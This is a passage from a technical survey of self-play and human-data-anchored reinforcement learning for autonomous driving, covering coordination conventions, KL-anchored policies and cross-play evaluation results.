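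Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, explain why training stops there. They show that updating a shared network on each agent's own reward amounts to improving one randomly chosen agent while all the others keep the current policy. In the merging game, the slope for that one car is $11 - 14y$, where $y$ is the yielding probability, and it reaches zero at 11/14. If both copies changed together, each would instead average

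$$4(1-y) - 14(1-y)^2,$$

which is highest at $y = 6/7$. There each car would get 0.29 instead of 0.21. Training doesn't stay at that point, because a single car could still gain by going slightly more often.

Vadori and colleagues prove that training reaches such an equilibrium if every worthwhile change of policy also raises some overall measure of skill. The proof doesn't cover the merging game, where a car gains by switching to always yielding if the others yield half the time, but gains by switching back if the others always yield, so no measure can rise with both changes. Training with small learning steps still settles at yielding 11/14 of the time, but large steps can overshoot in both directions.

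Even 0.29 is far below the average of 2 that a convention would bring, and better training can't make up the difference. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) show this in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, using a game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. Copies of one network that receive the same observation can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds half the time. When Patil and colleagues gave each player a random number that the other could also see, and let the network use the ranking of the two numbers, the success rate rose to 100%.

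The players had to broadcast those numbers, which is a kind of message, though a meaningless one. Cars without a radio link need a difference between them that both can already see.

### Who is nearer

Drivers can usually use their positions to settle who goes first. If both cars follow the rule that the nearer car goes first, they always reach one of the game's two stable outcomes, in which one car goes and the other yields. They therefore never crash, and neither gains by breaking the rule.

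However, both cars have to read the cue the same way. If each independently misjudges who is nearer 5% of the time, both go in 4.75% of meetings, about as often as with no cue. The cars still average 1.3, because standoffs fall from 62% to 4.75%. Mistakes are also most likely when the cars are almost level.

Human drivers use similar cues. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge from two lanes into one, controlling only their speed. The drivers couldn't see or hear each other, neither had the right of way, and every trial began on a collision course. Two things predicted who went first: which car would be ahead at the merge point if both kept their speed, and how much their speeds differed. In five of the ten conditions that gave one car an advantage, the same car went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision.

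When neither car had an advantage, each went first about half the time, and the drivers took longest to resolve the conflict. This condition also had the most collisions, 5 in 90 trials, but the other conditions had between 1 and 4, so the difference could be chance.

At the start of most trials, one driver accelerated and the other braked, which suggests they already expected the same outcome. But each pair merged 110 times, so the drivers may have learned each other's habits, much as two cars trained together do.

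### Road rules that emerged in a 2020 simulation

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether shared rules would develop without being programmed. All the cars used one policy, trained by PPO with a central critic. A car received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for abrupt actions and for the distance still to go. There were no reward terms for lanes, traffic lights or priority.

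The cars sensed their surroundings through a simulated lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, with a range of 50 metres. The policy received the last five scans so that it could estimate how fast other cars were moving. To imitate poor perception, the researchers deleted a random share of the measurements at every step.

They report seven behaviours:

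- The cars stopped at traffic signals.
- They kept to lanes.
- The car that reached an intersection first also left it first about 85% of the time.
- They used a one-bit signal to indicate their heading.
- On a highway, faster and slower cars used different lanes.
- They kept a safe following distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for recorded human drivers.
- They kept a safe distance from pedestrians at a crosswalk.

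Crowding and poor perception both encouraged these rules. A car alone at an intersection had no reason to obey the signal, and violations became rarer as the researchers added cars. With few cars, traffic circled the middle of the intersection as if at a roundabout, while with eight it formed two lanes on the right-hand side. Cars also followed lanes more consistently when 25% or 50% of the lidar measurements were missing, but training went badly at 75%. A car with poor perception has more to gain from knowing where others are likely to be, since one that sees everyone clearly may be able to cross safely even on red.

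The one-bit signal worked like a turn signal that only a following car could receive. It became more informative as the cars' lidar got worse, matching the sender's heading more closely. Pal and colleagues measured how informative the signal was, which doesn't establish that it prevented crashes.

The rules only partly matched those of human traffic. The policy received the state of a traffic signal as a plain number, and the researchers had to watch each trained policy to find out which number it treated as red. On the highway, the faster cars used the right-hand lane, which is usually for slower traffic in countries that drive on the right. Neither choice matters as long as every car runs the same policy.

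### Partners trained apart

Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first meeting, with no time to adapt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms that must deal with each other in new situations every day. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also class driving as a zero-shot problem and exclude it from their proposals for teams under a single operator.

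Hu and colleagues explain the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two players trained together learn to pull the same one of the nine and get 1 each time. Players from separate training runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Strangers do better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which they can each identify because it is the only one with a different payoff.

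Other-Play is a training method that finds this lever. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the return that the two players share and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. The method picks a relabelling at random in each training episode and applies it to the partner's policy $\pi^2$. A habit such as "always pull lever 3" then stops paying, because the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine.

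The payoffs in the merging game don't depend on the slope, so "uphill" and "downhill" are interchangeable labels. Under Other-Play's relabelling, a car that follows "uphill goes first" would meet a partner with the opposite rule half the time. The cars would then either both go or both wait, lowering the overall average payoff to −1.5. The car would do better to ignore the slope. "Nearer" and "further" aren't interchangeable on a real road, because the nearer car can clear the gap sooner, so a car trained with Other-Play could still use a rule based on distance.

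Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players can't see their own cards. Self-play agents scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents scored 15.32 with agents from other runs, and 22.07 when they also trained to predict which of their cards were playable. When 20 people played with the agents, the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and a leading self-play agent averaged 9.15.

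More recent work has reduced the gap further, at least in small games. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents on a small grid head for four destinations and earn the highest reward if each chooses a different one. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with separately trained partners. The best earlier method tested scored 236 with such partners. The paper's own method penalises training partners for entering certain states, which forces them to solve the task in other ways, and then trains the main agent with them. Agents trained this way scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with partners from other runs of the same method. However, traffic allows many more conventions than this game, in which the agents can divide the destinations in only 24 ways.

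### Which driving rules are arbitrary

Pal and colleagues point out that driving on the left is no better or worse than driving on the right, but that choosing one side makes roads safer and faster. Other rules divide in a similar way:

| Rule | What is arbitrary | What has a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to one side | Left or right | Having a side prevents head-on crashes |
| Obey traffic lights | Which colour means stop | Crossing streams have to take turns |
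| Use a passing lane | Which lane it is | Slow cars don't hold up fast ones |
| Give way to one side at unmarked junctions | Left or right | Cars that arrive together need a tie-break |
| First to arrive goes first | Very little | It keeps the average wait short |
| Keep a safe following distance | Very little | Cars need room to stop |

Giving a main road priority makes sense because it keeps the busier road moving, but it also depends on convention, since a line painted across the side road has no effect unless drivers agree on what it means.

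Other-Play avoids arbitrary conventions where it can. In its lever game, two players score only if they choose the same lever, and Other-Play chooses the single lever worth 0.9 over nine interchangeable levers worth 1.0. Drivers have no similar way to avoid choosing a side of the road, because driving down the middle is not a workable alternative. Self-play will settle on a side, but nothing in the training favours the local one. A policy needs information about where it will drive to follow rules like these.

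### Self-play on a map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu tested which human rules a policy learns without such information. They followed the general design of GIGAFLOW but trained on a map of their own Estonian city, where they hope to deploy a policy. The map has 436 km of lanes and includes roundabouts, small residential junctions and intersections with up to 16 incoming lanes.

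Each training episode took place in an area 200 metres square and lasted 20 to 40 seconds. It contained 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, a tenth of them parked at the roadside. The researchers added up to 48 more stationary vehicles, as well as pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths. Drivers earned 0.25 for each waypoint. They lost reward for collisions, touching the road edge and crossing a red light, with weights set randomly for each driver. Smaller reward terms covered comfort, position in the lane and direction of travel.

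The researchers did not penalise drivers for crossing a stop line. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers wanted cars to stop only when they had to give way. They also had no general way to calculate whether a driver had given way.

Two networks of about 600,000 parameters each were trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. One, called Deep Sets, has a memory and collected 630 years of driving experience. The other, a Transformer, receives only the current observation. It runs more slowly, so it collected 57 years. The table compares them with GIGAFLOW. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

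| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, overall score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

On CARLA, the Transformer did poorly mainly because it broke rules. It completed 84% of the official routes on average, but violations cut its score to 29. Over all three sets of routes, it collided with vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once, which is broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's record. In Waymax, it collided about five times as often as GIGAFLOW, but less than half as often as the best system before GIGAFLOW.

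The researchers watched 117 of the stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

### Who gives way at a stop line

The researchers then built 63 scenes on the Tartu map to test right of way directly. In each, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed. The same Transformer policy drove both cars.

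The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although human rules would have given it priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the order in only one scene. The cars evidently settled who went first in some other way, probably based on position and speed, and it worked because both of them used it.

A policy that avoids collisions with copies of itself therefore doesn't necessarily follow human right of way. Suppose a human driver on the main road always goes, and the policy, coming from the side road, goes 59% of the time. With the payoffs of the merging game, the policy would average −5.5 per meeting. If the policy were on the main road and a human were waiting at the stop line, both would wait in 59% of meetings. These figures assume that neither driver reacts to the other. On a real road, one of them would often brake in time, but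 the policy would then be relying on braking that it never needed among its copies.

The cars did follow some human rules. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it moved to the correct lane first. For left turns, however, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. Turning from the correct lane helps a car avoid others whatever priority rule they follow, so self-play can teach it even if the cars don't share a rule for what a sign means.

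### Pedestrians, red lights and standoffs

The policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 crosswalk scenes. Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed a zebra crossing in Munich where about three-quarters of human drivers slowed down and just over half stopped. The comparison is only rough because the situations weren't identical.

When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The researchers count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives 85%. But the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and couldn't flinch or turn back, so passing close behind one was safer in training than it would be on a street.

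The Transformer also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light. The simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and penalises a car for touching the line while it is red. Some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched. Most of the others came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully in the intersection when the light turns red.

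The policy also got into standoffs. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked in time, but then neither moved again. In self-play, the oncoming car would have been a copy of the policy that had learned to resolve such situations, but CARLA's cars had not learned this. The researchers list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely causes of the gap to GIGAFLOW. Memory didn't solve the problem, since Deep Sets got stuck about four times as often as the Transformer on the official routes, although those cases also include cars that stopped in tight turns.

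During training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to avoid colliding with a careless one.

### Whether more training would help

Sisask and colleagues suggest that longer training and larger networks may close part of the gap. GIGAFLOW's results partly support this. It had far more experience and rarely ran a red light, even though Sisask and colleagues believe it models lights in much the same way as their own system. It also had almost no stop-sign violations, but they found conflicting statements about whether it received a reward for stopping.

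Training at larger scale is less likely to help with an arbitrary rule. If crossing a stop line carries no penalty and the copies already avoid each other, further training gives them no reason to prefer the order human drivers follow. Better rewards could give them one. The researchers propose penalising cars that drive through an intersection on red, which would close the loophole. They also propose penalising cars that pass a waiting pedestrian.

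Imperfect sensors might also help. In the experiments of Pal and colleagues, cars relied more on lanes and signals when they perceived each other poorly. The Tartu policies received exact positions for the vehicles around them, but the researchers plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to match real sensors. These changes could make a stop line more useful as a shared cue, though the copies might still settle into letting the side road go first. The researchers suggest combining self-play with human driving data for rules that are hard to write as a reward, such as giving way at a stop line.

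## Using human driving data to select human conventions

The Tartu cars never collided at a stop line, but the car on the main road gave way more than half the time. Their reward did not favour the human convention that this car goes first. If a reward covers only goals and collisions, any convention that all the cars follow can earn about the same reward, just as both conventions in the merging game are worth 4.

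Ten independent rules with two options each, such as left or right, would make 1,024 workable sets of rules, and self-play could settle on any of them. But choosing between two options takes very little information. Suppose the uphill car goes first in 95% of meetings under one convention and in 5% under the other. Seeing one uphill car go first multiplies the odds in favour of the first convention by 19, and seeing three multiplies them by 6,859. Three observations can't teach a network to steer and judge gaps, but self-play can teach those skills without human data.

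### Twenty observations and a side of the road

An early method that divides the work in this way is observationally augmented self-play, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) introduced in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They assume that the group a policy will join already follows some stable convention. In principle, one could list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that best fits the group's observed behaviour, but this is impractical in complex games. Their method instead runs self-play with an extra term in the objective:

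$$\text{expected return} + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is a small set of observed situations and actions, and $\lambda$ is the weight on matching them.

In one traffic game, ten agents cross a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one population did badly when placed in a population with the opposite habit. A new agent needed only 20 observations, two from each driver, to learn which side to drive on. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove poorly.

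Training with observations can also reach a convention that self-play almost never finds. In another of their games, two players can each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Players trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, but those also trained on a moderate number of observations of hunters often did.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also analyse a simplified learning process in which players take turns switching to their best reply. They prove that starting from the observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention, and that a suitable observation enlarges it. The proof requires that the more closely one player follows a convention, the more reason the others have to follow it. The merging game meets this condition, because the more often the uphill car goes, the more the downhill car gains by yielding.

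However, keeping the extra term throughout training can create new equilibria. Suppose five people each choose A or B and earn a point for every other person who makes the same choice. If the data force one person always to choose A, the other four can settle on B, an outcome that wouldn't be stable without the data. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero, although a fixed weight worked in their experiments.

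### Training an anchor policy

Twenty observations cover very few of the situations that arise in traffic. Newer systems therefore train a network on the human data first, so that it can estimate what a person would do in situations outside the recordings. This network is the anchor policy. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers work out the actions that would reproduce the recorded drivers' movements in the simulator.
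2. They train the anchor $\tau$ to give those actions a high probability, which is known as behavioural cloning.
3. They freeze the anchor.
4. They train a separate policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities differ from the anchor's.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the $M$ observations in a batch and added to the PPO loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o_j)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_j)\big)$$

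$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The observations come from the policy's own driving, so the anchor influences the policy even where no human was recorded. The car doesn't need the anchor after training.

The merging game shows the effect of the weight. Suppose human drivers mostly let the uphill car go first, so the anchor yields 10% of the time when driving uphill and 90% when driving downhill. The policy starts with the opposite tendency, yielding 60% of the time uphill and 50% downhill, as the two learners did in the earlier example.

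| Weight $\lambda$ | Uphill car yields after training | Downhill car yields after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 99.1% |

A weight of 0.1 is too small to overcome the bad start, and the cars still learn the wrong convention. A weight of 1 reverses the order within a few steps, but the uphill car still occasionally yields when it should go.

### The direction of the divergence

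The KL divergence between two policies depends on which comes first. Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time and goes the other 10%. The table gives the divergence between this anchor and several policies, in both directions.

| Policy yields | $D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| Never | infinite | 2.30 |

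Forward KL, which puts the anchor first, gives an extremely large penalty for abandoning something that humans do. Reverse KL, which puts the policy first, gives its largest penalties for doing something that humans almost never do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes forward KL as tending to cover all the common behaviours and reverse KL as tending to concentrate on one. If human drivers behind a double-parked van sometimes wait and sometimes pull around it, forward KL favours a policy that does both, while reverse KL may allow a policy that does only one.

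The direction also affects how well a policy can unlearn the anchor's mistakes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a study of language-model training, derives the best policy in each case when the rewards are fixed:

$$\text{forward: } \pi^*(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{Z - R(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \pi^*(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}$$

$R(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and $Z$ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If going and yielding have the same reward, both formulas return the anchor's probabilities, so the car follows human habits. Suppose instead that the other car is certain to go, so going has a reward of −10 and yielding has a reward of 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, the anchor's 10% chance of going falls to 0.84% under forward KL and to about two in a million under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore keeps more of a bad human habit, although it still removes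 most of it.

An overconfident anchor can also make learning unstable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reduced the spread of a cloned policy's actions while keeping its average action the same, and the penalty and its gradients exploded as the spread approached zero. Forward KL should be less vulnerable when the actions are discrete. Its gradient for each action's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is the policy's probability minus the anchor's (*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, 2026), so it always lies between −1 and 1.

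### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the method to driving. They trained their anchor on 30 minutes of Waymo data, made up of 200 nine-second scenes. They used only the sensor-carrying car's trajectory, because the positions of other vehicles are less accurate. The policy chose among 651 combinations of acceleration and steering, and the weight on the forward KL penalty was 0.06. It trained on the same 200 scenes for 140 million steps, taking about five days on one GPU.

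They then tested it in 10,000 new scenes, controlling one randomly chosen car among replayed human drivers. The table gives percentages of test drives.

| Training method | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.3 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| One learner among replayed cars, with anchor | 72.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

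The anchor nearly halved collisions in self-play and raised the success rate. However, the anchored policy trained alone among replayed cars had even fewer collisions, so self-play's advantage here was in reaching goals and staying on the road.

The effect was much larger where cars had to coordinate. In the training scenes, 73% of vehicles never crossed another's path. Among those that did, plain self-play cars collided with replayed drivers 40 to 65% of the time, while the anchored cars' collision rate with replayed drivers was only about 5 to 8 percentage points higher than in self-play. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the anchored cars anticipated human drivers better and kept more distance. Cars trained only with copies of themselves may drive closer together than human reaction times allow, because each can rely on the others to behave as it would.

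The policy also learned to avoid many of the anchor's mistakes. When every car in the training scenes used the same policy, 13.1% of the cloned drivers left the road, compared with 3.5% of the anchored ones. But more cars left the road as the weight on the anchor increased, which fits the calculation above, where forward KL keeps part of a bad habit.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also examined failures in 200 scenes. About 35% came from failing to anticipate a replayed driver, 25% from sharp turns, and 35% from unreachable goals or errors in the data. They leave open whether a KL penalty can make up for everything missing from the reward.

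### SPACeR's larger reference model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small cloned anchor with a large traffic model. SMART predicts each road user's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word, and *SPACER* uses a version fine-tuned in closed-loop simulation with CAT-K. This reference model receives the state of the whole scene and gives each driver a separate probability distribution over 200 possible movements. The policy receives only its own driver's observation but chooses among the same 200 movements, so the two are easy to compare.

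SPACeR uses a reverse KL penalty and can also add a reward of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions that are more likely under the reference model. The KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement in realism. On the WOSAC realism score, the policy reached 0.70 with only the driving rewards, 0.69 with a goal reward and the likelihood reward, and 0.73 with a goal reward and the KL penalty. It reached 0.74 with the KL penalty and penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but no goal reward. A human reference can therefore replace the goal reward, which encourages cars to rush.

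The finished policy has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million for the reference model. On one processor, it simulates 212 scenes per second, while the reference model simulates 22.5. This speed is useful for testing other planners, which requires simulating many road users. In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for human-regularised PPO and 0.766 for CAT-K. But SPACeR had fewer collisions and road departures than CAT-K. For pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 0.729, compared with 0.648 for plain self-play.

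The quality of the reference model mattered little. The policy reached 0.732 even with a much smaller reference model that scored only 0.636. Chang and colleagues conclude that the reference acts as a loose guide rather than a target to copy, and that the policy corrects the reference's weaknesses by driving in the simulator. The reference model has information the policy lacks, which may be a drawback. If the reference brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, the policy has to match that braking without knowing the reason.

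### Spiced self-play

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to a small cloned anchor and trained at a far larger scale. They call the method spiced self-play because it adds only a pinch of human data. As in the 2024 system, 30 minutes of driving from 200 scenes are enough to train the anchor, and the penalty is forward KL, now with a fixed weight of 0.075.

| | Human-regularised PPO | SPACeR | Spiced self-play |
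|---|---|---|---|
| Human data for the anchor | 30 minutes | Waymo training set | 30 minutes |
| KL direction | Forward | Reverse | Forward |
| Scenes for self-play | 200 | 10,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Training steps | 140 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Training time, one processor | 5 days | 1–2 days | 15 hours |

Spiced self-play processes about 370,000 steps per second, over a thousand times as many as the 2024 system, and needs only a consumer graphics card. Its 20 billion steps amount to about 63 years of driving.

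In 10,000 new scenes with replayed human drivers, plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of drives. With the 30-minute anchor, the rate fell to 0.7%. The imitation model SMART, with closed-loop fine-tuning, had a rate of 1.6% after training on the full Waymo dataset, which contains 52 days of driving, about 2,500 times as much as the anchor. Imitation did much worse with less data. SMART models trained on 30 minutes, three hours and 30 hours had at-fault collision rates of 12.5%, 6.9% and 3.3%.

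These results support dividing the work between human data and self-play. The 30-minute anchor drives poorly, completing only 37% of its drives among replayed humans without leaving the road or colliding. Its mistakes matter less when the policy anchored to it learns from the consequences of its own driving. Self-play didn't fully correct them, however, since the car left the road in 1.4% of drives with the anchor, compared with 0.6% with plain self-play.

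### Less severe crashes and slower driving

The anchor also made collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by estimating the change in the tested car's velocity at impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury.

| | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Average change in velocity | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
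| Largest change in velocity | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The average hides most of the improvement. The last row corresponds to about 50 severe collisions without the anchor and one with it.

Much of this may come from slower driving. The unanchored cars finished in 3.8 seconds on average and the anchored ones in 6.4, so the anchor counteracts the incentive to rush that discounting creates. It also kept the cars closer to the recorded human's position, cutting the average distance ahead or behind from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the average sideways distance from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

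A slower car can avoid collisions without following any human rule about who goes first. In the researchers' videos, anchored cars also left larger gaps, cut in less and yielded at intersections, which suggests that they learned more than to drive slowly. But the videos don't show how much each change helped to avoid collisions. Researchers could separate the effect of speed from that of the other changes by comparing the anchored policy with an unanchored self-play policy that drives at the same speed.

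The anchor raised the WOSAC realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, compared with 0.755 for the imitation model. More human data didn't raise it further, so Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the cloned anchor limits the score. The imitation model collided more often despite its higher score. Harmless departures from the recording can also lower the score. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated one drove straight on and received a low map score even though it stayed on the road.

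Spiced self-play closed 60% of the gap between plain self-play and imitation on this score, and SPACeR closed 55% in its own tests. SPACeR's rerun of human-regularised PPO closed only 11%, even though it also used a cloned anchor. It trained for far fewer steps than spiced self-play and had no memory, but neither paper isolates the cause.

### Harder scenes and reactive traffic

For a harder test, Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed others most often. They ran each scene ten times. The table gives the percentage of drives with an at-fault collision, with margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points.

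| Policy | Among replayed humans | Among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without anchor | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Self-play, 3-hour anchor | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Self-play, 30-hour anchor | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Imitation, 52 days of data | 2.7 | not reported |

All the rates are higher among replayed humans than in the ordinary scenes. The paper describes the margins over the other methods as unchanged, but the 30-minute anchor's lead over imitation almost disappears. The anchor cuts collisions by a little under half compared with plain self-play, instead of by two-thirds as in the ordinary scenes. This is still remarkable for so little data, but it doesn't show that 30 minutes of data are better than 52 days when drivers have to negotiate.

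Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because replayed drivers can cut in sharply. Among IDM cars, which do react, the 30-minute anchor brought a smaller improvement, from 3.8% to 2.8%. However, because IDM cars brake readily, this test can miss failures to follow human conventions about priority. Neither test includes a person who might respond to the car's hesitation by going first.

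The researchers say they don't fully understand the anchor's effect, including how much its uncertainty and driving ability matter. In the hard scenes, the three-hour anchor was no more effective than the 30-minute one, although it drove better. One way to investigate would be to train anchors that differ only in their confidence, as the 2022 study of overconfident cloned policies did outside driving.

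### Writing the conventions into the reward

The main alternative is to add a reward term for each behaviour that engineers want. GIGAFLOW uses nine hand-designed terms. Engineers can inspect these terms and write them for events too rare to appear in half an hour of recordings. A penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road also works in a country where nobody has collected data, whereas an anchor trained on American driving would favour the right-hand side in London.

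People can't easily write down everything that good drivers do. Cornelisse and Vinitsky warn that nobody knows exactly what reward human driving corresponds to, and that extra reward terms can produce unintended behaviour. The Tartu cars' detour around red lights is an example. An anchor can learn behaviour such as giving way from recordings that contain it, without needing a formula.

The experiments don't yet show which approach works better. In spiced self-play, the fall from 2.1% to 0.7% measures what the anchor adds to a very simple reward with no term for speed, comfort or lanes. A carefully designed reward might have achieved part of the same improvement. Engineers could also combine the two approaches, using a penalty for clear rules such as stopping at red lights and an anchor for habits that are harder to define, such as how large a gap to leave when merging.

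## How trained policies cope with unfamiliar road users

Whether engineers use an anchor or a hand-written reward, the policy has to drive among road users it never trained with. In a fair test, researchers would train one policy with each kind of partner and then test every policy with every kind of partner, using the same scenes and the same rule for assigning fault.

### Six kinds of test partner

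| Test partner | What a failure can reveal | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | Poor control, gridlock | Reliance on conventions that only the copies follow |
| Separately trained policies | Reliance on arbitrary conventions | Habits that every run learns from the same simulator |
| IDM traffic | Reliance on others to swerve or negotiate | Pushy driving, because IDM cars brake for it |
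| Replayed humans | Clashes with human paths and timing | How people would have reacted |
| Reactive human models | Clashes with human habits when both sides can react | Situations that the model itself gets wrong |
| Live people | What people do when the car hesitates or pushes in | Rare events, because people can drive only so many encounters |

Researchers usually test a trained policy with copies of itself, traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), or replayed human trajectories, because all three take little compute to simulate. Cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs, is less common, and tests with live people are the most expensive.

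A single result from such a grid is hard to interpret. If a self-play policy crashes more among IDM cars than among copies of itself, IDM cars may be unfamiliar to it, or they may be harder for any planner to drive among. Testing other planners in the same two kinds of traffic helps distinguish these explanations.

### Eight kinds of traffic in the same scenes

Distelzweig and colleagues come close to this test. They picked 1,000 Waymo scenes with many crossing paths and near-collisions, then ran each planner through them in eight kinds of traffic. One used SMART, the imitation model, as a reactive stand-in for people. Four used a separately trained, reward-conditioned self-play policy, set to drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles. The table gives the at-fault collision rate for six of the eight kinds of traffic, as a percentage of drives.

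| Tested planner | Plain self-play cars | IDM | SMART | Aggressive | Cautious | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play policy | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| SMART (imitation) | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 17.9 | 35.7 | 8.7 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play fallback | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 11.5 |

The self-play policy collided eight times as often among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as among other self-play cars, and over 40 times as often among cars replaying recorded human driving. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to its training partners.

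But all four planners had their lowest collision rate among the self-play cars, including SMART, which never trained with them. Self-play cars are evidently easy to drive among. They may be good at getting out of the way, and they probably also leave the scene sooner, because the simulator removes cars that reach their goals. Replacing IDM traffic with self-play traffic cut PDM-Closed's collision rate by about half, SMART's by three-quarters and the self-play policy's by seven-eighths. Familiarity therefore explains only part of the self-play policy's eightfold difference.

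The results with replayed humans are stronger evidence of overfitting, because no other planner did nearly as badly with them. A policy that expects other drivers to make room will hit cars that never do. Despite its 3.1%, PDM-Closed isn't a model to follow, since it reached its goal in only 21% of those scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play policy.

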